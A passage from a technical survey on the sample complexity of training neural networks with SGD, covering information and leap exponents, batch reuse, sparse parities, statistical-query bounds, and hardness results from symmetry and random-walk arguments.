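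The gradient of the squared loss is linear in the label, so online SGD makes only correlational queries. Using an example twice changes this. Take a hidden unit σ(⟨w, x⟩) that starts at w = 0, and consider only the part of the gradient that involves the label. A step of size η on the example (x, y) moves the weights to ησ′(0)yx. On the same example, the input to the unit is now ησ′(0)‖x‖²y. Since ‖x‖² is about d, this is of the same order as y if η is about 1/d. A second step on the example adds

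ηy · σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y) · x

to the weights. This is x multiplied by a nonlinear function of the label, and expanding σ′ gives terms in y², y³ and so on. On a fresh example x′, the unit's input would depend on ⟨x, x′⟩ instead of ‖x‖², which makes the effect smaller by a factor of about √d.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) call this hidden progress in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, because the first step can leave the weights uncorrelated with u and still make the second step useful. In simulations, they trained a single ReLU unit with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. On h₃, two steps on the same batch produced a clear overlap with u, while fresh batches produced none.

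On h₄, neither method worked within a fixed number of steps. Because h₄ is even, the gradient does not favor u over −u, except through the small overlap the weights happen to have at the start. As in Glasgow's analysis of XOR, that overlap can grow exponentially during training, but the time needed increases with log d.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, analysed longer training, which let them cover even links too. They prove that if SGD takes two steps on each batch, a two-layer network learns any single-index polynomial with a sample size of d times a power of log d. The proof shows that for every polynomial link, some power of the label has information exponent at most 2, and that the power needed is bounded by a constant that depends only on the link's degree. For other links, their bound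 is about d^(k*−1) samples when k* is at least 2.

The training procedure differs somewhat from standard practice in that it trains the layers separately, uses polynomial activations with random coefficients, and averages new weights with old ones to control the noise. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the degree. But when Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on h₃, using plain gradient descent on one fixed batch, the network reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Online SGD did not find u even with on the order of d² examples.

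These results disprove a conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that reusing data could lower the cost no further than d^(k/2), the limit for correlational query algorithms.

Reuse helps only if the steps are large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, calculated how the cost depends on the size η of the first of the two steps. Under suitable conditions on the activation, their formula for h₄ gives the smaller of

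d³ and d/(ηd)²,

up to logarithmic factors. At η = 1/d the cost is about d, at η = d^(−3/2) it is d², and at η = d^(−2) or below it is d³, no better than online SGD. This may explain a puzzle about gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. On a fixed dataset gradient flow uses every example at every moment, yet its best known guarantees still depend on the information exponent.

Tsiolis and colleagues also square the label without taking two steps on the same layer. For each example, they first update the output weight and then use its new value to compute the gradient for the hidden weights. The updated output weight contains a term proportional to y, which multiplies the y already in the gradient. If the step on the output weight is large enough, this again lowers the number of examples needed for h₄ to about d.

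Changing the loss can also let online algorithms escape the information exponent, a result that Tsiolis and colleagues credit to Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024). While the network's output is close to zero, the gradient is the network's derivative times a function of the label, which is −y for squared error and −sign(y) for absolute error. For h₄, the average of sign(y)(⟨u, x⟩² − 1) is about −0.65, so with absolute error the early gradients are those of a target with information exponent 2.

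For links with k* above 2, the bound of Lee and colleagues is still well above the lower bound for general queries. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) close this gap up to logarithmic factors by transforming the labels and perturbing the weights, a form of smoothing. For the link z²e^(−z²), the number of samples their two-layer network needed grew roughly as d², compared with d³ in the earlier bound. If u has only s nonzero coordinates, with s much smaller than √d, about s^(k*) samples are enough.

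### The fourth Hermite polynomial in 1,000 dimensions

The table compares the methods on h₄. Only the kernel row includes the constant.

| Method | Samples | At d = 1,000 | Logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel methods | d⁴/24 | 42 billion | None in the lower bound |
| Online SGD on squared loss | d³ | 1 billion | None in the lower bound; the guarantee needs more than log² d, or 48, times as many |
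| Correlational queries | d² | 1 million | The lower bound is smaller by log²(qd); smoothed SGD needs extra logarithmic factors |
| General queries | d | 1,000 | None for the best algorithm; a power of log d for SGD with reused batches |

At this dimension, the guarantee for online SGD starts at about 48 billion samples, slightly more than a kernel method needs, so the theorems do not prove that SGD needs fewer. At d = 10,000, the guarantee starts at about 85 trillion samples, while the kernel method needs about 420 trillion. These figures leave out the unknown constants in the SGD guarantee.

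The query rows depend on equating tolerance with sampling error. Lee and colleagues point out that this is a heuristic, because the errors in real gradients are not adversarial and training on a fixed dataset is not limited to correlational queries.

### Leap complexity for sparse functions

For functions of a few unknown bits, the order in which a learner can find the bits matters as much as their number. The target can be written as a weighted sum of parities. In any ordering of its terms, each term adds some number of coordinates that no earlier term contains. The leap complexity is the largest of these numbers, minimized over all orderings.

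The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap complexity 1, because each term adds one new coordinate. Removing the middle term raises it to 2, because the learner then has to find x₂ and x₃ together. A 5-bit parity has only one term, so its leap complexity is 5.

The gradient for weight wⱼ of a hidden unit depends on E[y xⱼ σ′(⟨w, x⟩)]. On the staircase, x₁ correlates with the label by itself, so w₁ grows first. The function σ′(⟨w, x⟩) then contains a sizeable term proportional to w₁x₁, which makes the gradient for w₂ depend on the label's correlation with x₁x₂, so w₂ grows too. Once both weights are large, a term proportional to w₁w₂x₁x₂ makes the gradient for w₃ depend on the label's correlation with x₁x₂x₃, and w₃ grows.

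On the 5-bit parity, the gradient for w₁ depends on the coefficient of x₂x₃x₄x₅ in σ′(⟨w, x⟩). This coefficient is roughly proportional to w₂w₃w₄w₅, which is about d^(−2) if every weight starts at about 1/√d. The sampling error with n samples is about 1/√n, so detecting the signal takes about d⁴ samples.

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz showed that a leap complexity of 1 is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for SGD on a two-layer network to learn a sparse function from a number of samples proportional to d. Their 2023 paper extended the analysis to larger leaps. It describes training as a series of plateaus near saddle points, which the network leaves when it finds the next group of coordinates. In some settings, they prove that about d^(leap−1) samples are enough for leaps above 2. Dandi and colleagues summarise the costs of online SGD with the same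 formula as for the information exponent, which gives the following scales:

| Target on uniform bits | Leap complexity | Online SGD | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | d³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d log d | d³ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d log d | d⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 5 | d⁴ | d⁵ |

Training the features therefore saves a factor of about d² on the staircase but only about d on the parity. Reusing batches or changing the loss does not lower the leap complexity of a parity. Its labels are only +1 and −1, so every function of a label y has the form a + by and adds no information.

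### Learning uniform parities with SGD

The query bound suggests how wide a network must be, and how much data it needs, to learn a k-sparse parity. Let N be the number of candidate parities, about dᵏ/k!. A network with W hidden units makes dW correlational queries about its hidden layer at each step. If each of T steps uses n fresh examples, so that τ² is about 1/n, the bound q ≥ Nτ² becomes

W × (total number of samples) ≥ N/d.

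This is about d^(k−1)/k!. For the 5-sparse parities on 100 bits, the product must be at least about 753,000.

Singh and colleagues prove a more careful version of this trade-off, in which W counts only units that differ enough from each other. For fixed k and non-negative initial weights, the product is of order d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. Their construction shows how width can replace data. Each hidden unit receives only a pool of s bits. Smaller pools give a stronger signal, of order s^(−(k−1)/2), but covering all combinations then takes about (d/s)^(k−1) log d units.

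Barak and colleagues (2022) proved that networks whose width does not depend on d can also learn parities. According to Singh and colleagues, the proof uses hidden units that initially compute something like a majority vote of all the bits. For such a unit, the gradient is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) on the relevant bits and at most of order d^(−(k+1)/2) on the others. This difference, which Barak and colleagues call a Fourier gap, allows gradient descent to strengthen the relevant weights gradually while the loss stays almost flat, so a network can still be learning during a long plateau in the loss.

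Kou and colleagues (2024) showed that sign SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, learns k-sparse parities from about d^(k−1) samples. This matches the statistical-query lower bound stated in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025). By the calculation above, that bound applies to networks of fixed width, since wider networks make more queries per step. For k = 2, sign SGD needs about d samples, which agrees with Glasgow's result for XOR.

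## Gradient training that escapes the query bounds, and bounds proved for SGD itself

The query bounds assume that an adversary or added Gaussian noise perturbs every average the learner receives. In ordinary SGD, the gradient differs from the population gradient only because it is computed from particular examples. That difference carries information about those examples, and an algorithm that uses it can outperform every query algorithm, with parities as the standard example.

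### Solving for a parity

Take four input bits and an unknown parity on a set S. Let sⱼ be 1 if bit j belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The label is −1 exactly when an odd number of the bits in S are −1, so each example gives a linear equation modulo 2:

| Input | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1, +1) | −1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| (+1, −1, −1, +1) | −1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1, +1) | +1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |
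| (+1, −1, +1, −1) | −1 | s₂ + s₄ = 1 |

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the other two give s₁ = 1 and s₄ = 1. The target is therefore x₁x₃x₄.

Gaussian elimination can find any of the 2¹⁰⁰ parities on 100 random bits from fewer than 102 examples on average. A statistical-query algorithm with a tolerance of 0.01 needs about 10²⁶ queries for the same task. Elimination works because it uses the exact bits of each example, which are lost in an average over many examples.

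### A network that runs any algorithm

SGD with one example per step also has access to individual examples. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon used this access to build networks on which SGD simulates other learning algorithms. If some polynomial-time algorithm learns a class of targets to a certain accuracy, SGD on a suitable polynomial-size network achieves almost the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The initial weights depend on the algorithm but not on the target.

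Part of the network is an ordinary logic circuit that SGD never changes. Its units output 2 for true and −2 for false, and their activation function is flat for inputs beyond ±3/2. An AND unit, for example, adds its two inputs and subtracts 2. The result is 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. The activation function is flat at all three values, so the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is zero.

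Other weights serve as memory, each storing one bit in its sign. Control units determine which of these weights can change. A control unit can block a path between a memory weight and the output by pushing it onto a flat part of the activation function, which makes the gradient along that path zero. If the path is open and the network's output is wrong, the gradient step flips the weight's sign.

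SGD changes nothing when the output is correct, so the network can store an example only by getting it wrong. To learn a parity on d bits, it first checks whether the new input is a sum, modulo 2, of inputs it has already stored. If so, it computes the label from theirs. If not, it guesses a label at random and outputs the opposite, so that when the guess is right, the output is wrong and the gradient step writes the input and its label into memory. Half the guesses are right, so the network needs about 2d examples. For d = 100, that is about 200 examples and 10,100 bits of memory, plus a small counter.

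The construction still works if an error of at most 1/poly(d) disturbs every weight at every step. By contrast, gradient descent on the population loss fails to learn parities even when the Gaussian noise is exponentially small.

To escape the query bounds, gradient training must write a whole example into memory at once. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD cannot learn parities in fewer than 2^(d/24) steps if each weight has only about log d bits of precision and each step changes far fewer than d/log d weights. This bound applies to SGD on single examples, with no noise added to the gradient.

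### Batch size and precision

Averaging over a batch hides individual examples only if the learner cannot compute the average precisely enough. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues worked out how precise it must be. In their model, training draws b fresh examples per step, limits each gradient entry to the range from −1 to 1, and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. They found two thresholds:

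- If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can match any algorithm that learns from examples.
- If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the number of weights times the number of steps, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm.

The first threshold depends on how much one example can change a batch average. Changing one example can shift the average by 1/b, which is visible if the rounding is finer than that. The second threshold depends on sampling error, which is about 1/√b. If ρ is much larger than this, the rounded batch average is also a valid rounding of the population average, so it gives the learner no more information than a query would.

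For ρ = 0.001, SGD with batches of fewer than 125 examples can match any learner. Once the batch size exceeds about a million times a logarithmic factor, it can do no more than a statistical-query learner. Its power at batch sizes in between is unknown.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues get below the first threshold by extracting a single example from batch averages. Suppose b = 4 and three of the four examples in the first batch begin with a 1. The learner picks 1 as the first bit with probability ¾. It then draws a new batch and, for each later position, queries the fraction of examples that have a 1 both there and in the first position. If only one example in the new batch begins with a 1, each fraction is 0 or ¼, which gives that example's bit in that position. If several do, the learner fixes another bit and repeats. Extracting one example takes on the order of d steps.

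Gradient descent can match any algorithm that learns from n examples, even when it uses the same n examples at every step, as long as its precision is finer than 1/(8n). For a million examples, that precision takes about 23 bits.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues do not think that these constructions explain the success of deep learning. The networks need extremely specific initial weights and look nothing like the ones people train in practice. The constructions still rule out any theorem that SGD fails on parities for every network and every choice of initial weights, so a lower bound has to assume something about the network or its initial weights.

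### Ordinary problems where query bounds are too pessimistic

Query bounds can also be misleading for simple methods. Barzilai and Shamir collect several examples in which assuming adversarial errors makes a problem look harder than it is.

One example is a form of tensor PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction in noisy arrays of numbers. Each sample is a d × d matrix vvᵀ + Z, where v is an unknown unit vector and the entries of Z are independent standard Gaussian noise. A query bound suggests that finding v takes on the order of d² samples, but it takes only on the order of d. After averaging n samples, the noise multiplies the length of any vector by at most about 2√(d/n), while the signal multiplies the length of v by 1. For d = 1,000, a few thousand samples are therefore enough, rather than a million. A gradient method for this problem starts near a saddle point, where the gradient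 is small. Sampling noise does not cancel that gradient completely, although an adversary could.

The gap is larger for estimating the mean of a random matrix. Suppose no sample stretches any vector by a factor of more than 1, and we measure the error by the largest factor by which the error matrix stretches any vector. Averaging on the order of log d samples then gives any fixed accuracy, and SGD can compute this average, whereas query bounds suggest that the number of samples must grow as a power of d.

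Barzilai and Shamir add an example in which the target is one unknown coordinate xᵢ of d uniform bits. About log d examples are enough to identify it, and SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network needs only on the order of log d steps. Let d be 10,000, and consider an oracle that returns a whole vector and may add an error of length up to τ. The natural query is the average of yx/√d, a vector of length 1/√d, or 0.01. The oracle can replace this average with zero unless τ is below 0.01, and a tolerance that small seems to require about 10,000 samples.

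Measuring the error by the length of the whole vector is misleading here. If we query each coordinate separately, a tolerance of ⅓ is enough, and by Hoeffding's inequality we can answer all d queries with on the order of log d examples.

### Lower bounds from symmetry

The symmetry argument used earlier for noisy gradients also gives bounds for SGD without added noise. If the first-layer weights start as independent Gaussians, a fully connected network that learns one target must also learn every rotated version of it.

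Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, used this to bound the number of samples. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, and for some tasks the set of all rotated versions has a VC dimension of order d². By standard learning theory, the fully-connected network then needs on the order of d² samples. According to Abbe and Boix-Adserà's summary of the result, a convolutional network can learn the same task from a number of samples that does not grow with d, because its architecture does not treat all rotations alike.

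This argument is based on the number of samples, so it holds no matter how precisely the network computes its gradients. But it cannot give bounds much above d², because about d² examples usually contain enough information to identify the rotation. Larger bounds have to come from computational hardness.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove one such bound for SGD, in addition to their theorem on noisy gradients. The target is the sum of d uniform bits modulo 8, and the labels contain Gaussian noise. If the first-layer weights are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, a network that learns this target can also learn it after someone flips the signs of the bits in an unknown set T. The flipped sum is

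Σᵢ xᵢ − 2|T| + 4m,

where |T| is the size of T and m is the number of bits in T that equal −1 before the flip. Modulo 8, the last term is 0 if the parity x_T is +1 and 4 if it is −1. Anyone with noisy examples of the parity x_T, who knows the size of T, can therefore turn them into noisy examples of the flipped sum. A network that learned the flipped sum would reveal the parity.

Learning parities from noisy labels is a standard problem in cryptography, and researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. If they are right, SGD on a fully connected network of any depth cannot reduce its expected squared error on the sum modulo 8 to 0.0001 in polynomial time. The result also holds for batches and repeated passes over the same data. The argument needs the label noise, because Gaussian elimination would solve the problem without it.

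Both results depend on the inputs having the same symmetry as the starting weights. Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data usually lack it.

### One fixed parity

Symmetry gives no hardness result for the full parity, the product of all d bits. Reordering the bits leaves it unchanged, and flipping their signs changes at most its overall sign, so these symmetries don't produce a large family of targets. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that noisy gradient descent can learn the full parity from an unusual initialization, where each first-layer weight is 0, +1 or −1. But in experiments, networks with Gaussian initial weights fail to learn it.

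Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain this failure for two-layer ReLU networks. They use the correlation loss −E[y f(x)], which is 0 for the null predictor and −1 for a network that computes the parity exactly. The weights start as independent Gaussians, and each step follows the population gradient plus Gaussian noise. For any fixed parity on k bits, the loss stays within e^(−k/18) of zero with high probability, unless the number of steps or some other training parameter is exponential in k.

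The theorem's constants are large. With 100 hidden units, a standard deviation of 0.01 for both the starting weights and the noise, and a million steps, the theorem applies to the parity of all d bits (their product) only once d reaches about 1,300. At that point the correlation with the parity stays below 10⁻³¹. In practice, training fails at much smaller d.

The gradient for a hidden unit with weights w depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether the unit is on. Ignoring the bias, Shoshani and Shamir prove that for random Gaussian w,

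E_w[(E_x[x_S · 1{⟨w, x⟩ > 0}])²] < 6e^(−k/4),

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To see why, write the square as an average over two independent inputs x and x′. The probability that a random unit is on for both is

½ − arccos(c)/(2π), where c = ⟨x, x′⟩/d.

We can expand this in powers of c. The cʲ term contains products of at most j coordinates of x, which are uncorrelated with a parity on k bits if j is less than k. Only the terms of degree k and above remain, and their total is exponentially small.

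Some weights do give a large gradient. If w has equal weights on all the bits, the unit computes their majority, whose correlation with the full parity can be of order 1/√d. But such weights are very rare among random ones. The proof compares the real run with one that replaces every tiny gradient with zero. The second run is a random walk until it reaches weights with a large gradient, which is very unlikely in a reasonable number of steps.

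This argument requires the random walk to stay spherically symmetric. The squared loss adds terms that make the hidden units interact and break the symmetry, so for that loss Shoshani and Shamir cover only a single ReLU neuron. For even k of at least 4, some neuron has a squared error of at most 1 − 1/(8k²), but the error during training stays exponentially close to 1. The noise in ordinary SGD is not spherically symmetric either, so the argument does not cover it, but they conjecture that SGD also fails on parities for a very broad class of networks.

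### SGD as a random walk

Barzilai and Shamir prove bounds for ordinary SGD with one example per step, no added noise and no rescaling of the weights. The target depends on the input through r unknown directions. The network can have any architecture, as long as the input enters only through a first layer of m units.

They track the alignment between the first layer and the target, which is the cosine of the smallest angle between the span of the first-layer weight vectors and the span of the r directions. For one unit with weights w and one direction u, the alignment is |⟨w, u⟩|/(‖w‖‖u‖). It is about 1/√d at the start, and while it stays small, the network's output can correlate only weakly with the kinds of targets considered below.

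With a single unit, the gradient on example t is a number aₜ times the input xₜ. After T steps of size η, the weights are therefore

w = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_Tx_T).

If the inputs are Gaussian and every aₜ is a constant a, the sum is a random walk with no preferred direction. Its component along u has size about η|a|√T, while its total length is about η|a|√(Td), so the alignment remains about 1/√d.

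In real training, aₜ depends on xₜ and on all the earlier examples. If it were nonzero only on rare examples with an unusually large component along u, the weights could align with u faster. Barzilai and Shamir rule this out with the gradient condition number κ. For a single unit,

κ = (largest possible aₜ²) / (smallest average of aₜ² at any step).

With m units, the gradient with respect to their inputs replaces aₜ, and the denominator of κ is the smallest average over all directions in that m-dimensional space. For a ReLU unit trained with the correlation loss on a rapidly oscillating target sin(⟨u, x⟩), aₜ² is at most 1 and averages about ¼, since the unit is on half the time and the squared sine averages ½. This makes κ about 4.

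The population gradient also pulls the weights towards the target. Let ψ be an upper bound on its length when the alignment is small. Over T steps, this pull adds up to at most ηTψ, while the random walk moves about η√T in any one direction. The pull can dominate only when T exceeds about 1/ψ². Barzilai and Shamir prove that, up to that time, the alignment stays below a constant times

√(κmr log(Tdr/δ)/d),

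with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof has to deal with the fact that each step depends on all the earlier ones, but a small alignment keeps the pull weak, and a weak pull keeps the alignment small.

### Periodic targets and the information exponent

The first application is to the periodic target sin(⟨u, x⟩), with Gaussian inputs and u of length √d. Earlier hardness results for gradient methods on such targets relied on approximate gradients. Barzilai and Shamir consider a two-layer network that sums its hidden units, trained with the correlation loss and a learning rate of at most 1/d. For large enough d, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value, relative to the size of the outputs, for exp(d^⅓) steps. This guarantee fails with probability at most 2m·exp(−d^⅓), so the width m can be any polynomial in d.

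Therefore, no polynomial number of samples is enough, although other algorithms can learn these targets efficiently from exact labels. The result holds even if the hidden units are themselves sine functions and so have the same form as the target. The guarantee is weak in moderate dimensions, since exp(d^⅓) is about 22,000 for d = 1,000. Barzilai and Shamir note that any exponent below ½ can replace ⅓.

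The second application is to single-index targets with information exponent k. As in the earlier analysis of online SGD, the population gradient is at most of order A^(k−1), where A is the alignment. Since A starts at about 1/√d, SGD needs about d samples when k = 1 and about d^(k−1) when k ≥ 2, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k.

This matches the bound of Ben Arous and colleagues for SGD with rescaled weights. Their result also requires a learning rate of at most about d^(−k/2) for k of at least 2, whereas Barzilai and Shamir allow about d^(−½). For d = 1,000 and k = 4, these limits are about 0.000001 and 0.03, ignoring constants. However, Barzilai and Shamir's theorem requires a bounded target, so it doesn't cover the Hermite polynomial h₄, though it does cover z²e^(−z²), which has the same information exponent of 4.

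A third theorem extends the bound to several directions and to deep networks. One example is a product of r smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each applied to a different one of r orthogonal directions. Its information exponent is r, so SGD needs about d^(r−1) samples if κ and the width do not grow with d. The theorem requires d to exceed the square of the first layer's width, so a layer of 1,000 units needs more than a million input coordinates. The two-layer theorems don't need this condition because, with the correlation loss, each hidden unit trains independently of the others.

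### Training methods outside the theorems

The general theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The inputs have mean zero, no direction has heavy tails, and all inputs have nearly the same length. Gaussian inputs and uniform bits qualify.
- The first-layer weights start as independent draws with mean zero and variance 1/d, also without heavy tails.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of the first-layer units is bounded.
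- The learning rate is at most of order 1/√(md), with a further factor of 1/κ² and a logarithm.
- The gradient condition number κ is small compared with d.

The applications also assume Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss. The gradients of that loss match those of the squared loss only while the network's output is zero. The general theorem could cover the squared loss only if outputs and labels stayed bounded.

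The theorems do not cover reusing batches or transforming the labels, and earlier results show that either can reduce the number of samples needed to well below d^(k−1). The proofs use one fresh example per step. Barzilai and Shamir expect the sample bounds to carry over to batches of fresh examples, although larger batches could reduce the number of steps. The theorems do not cover training the first layer with adaptive methods such as Adam, but any method may train the later layers as long as the assumptions still hold.

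Barzilai and Shamir prove that κ stays bounded for two-layer networks with common activation functions, but for deeper networks they have to assume it. In the networks that simulate other algorithms, some units have gradients of exactly zero at some steps. This makes κ infinite, so the theorem does not contradict those networks' ability to learn parities. Whether κ becomes large only in such contrived networks is an open question.
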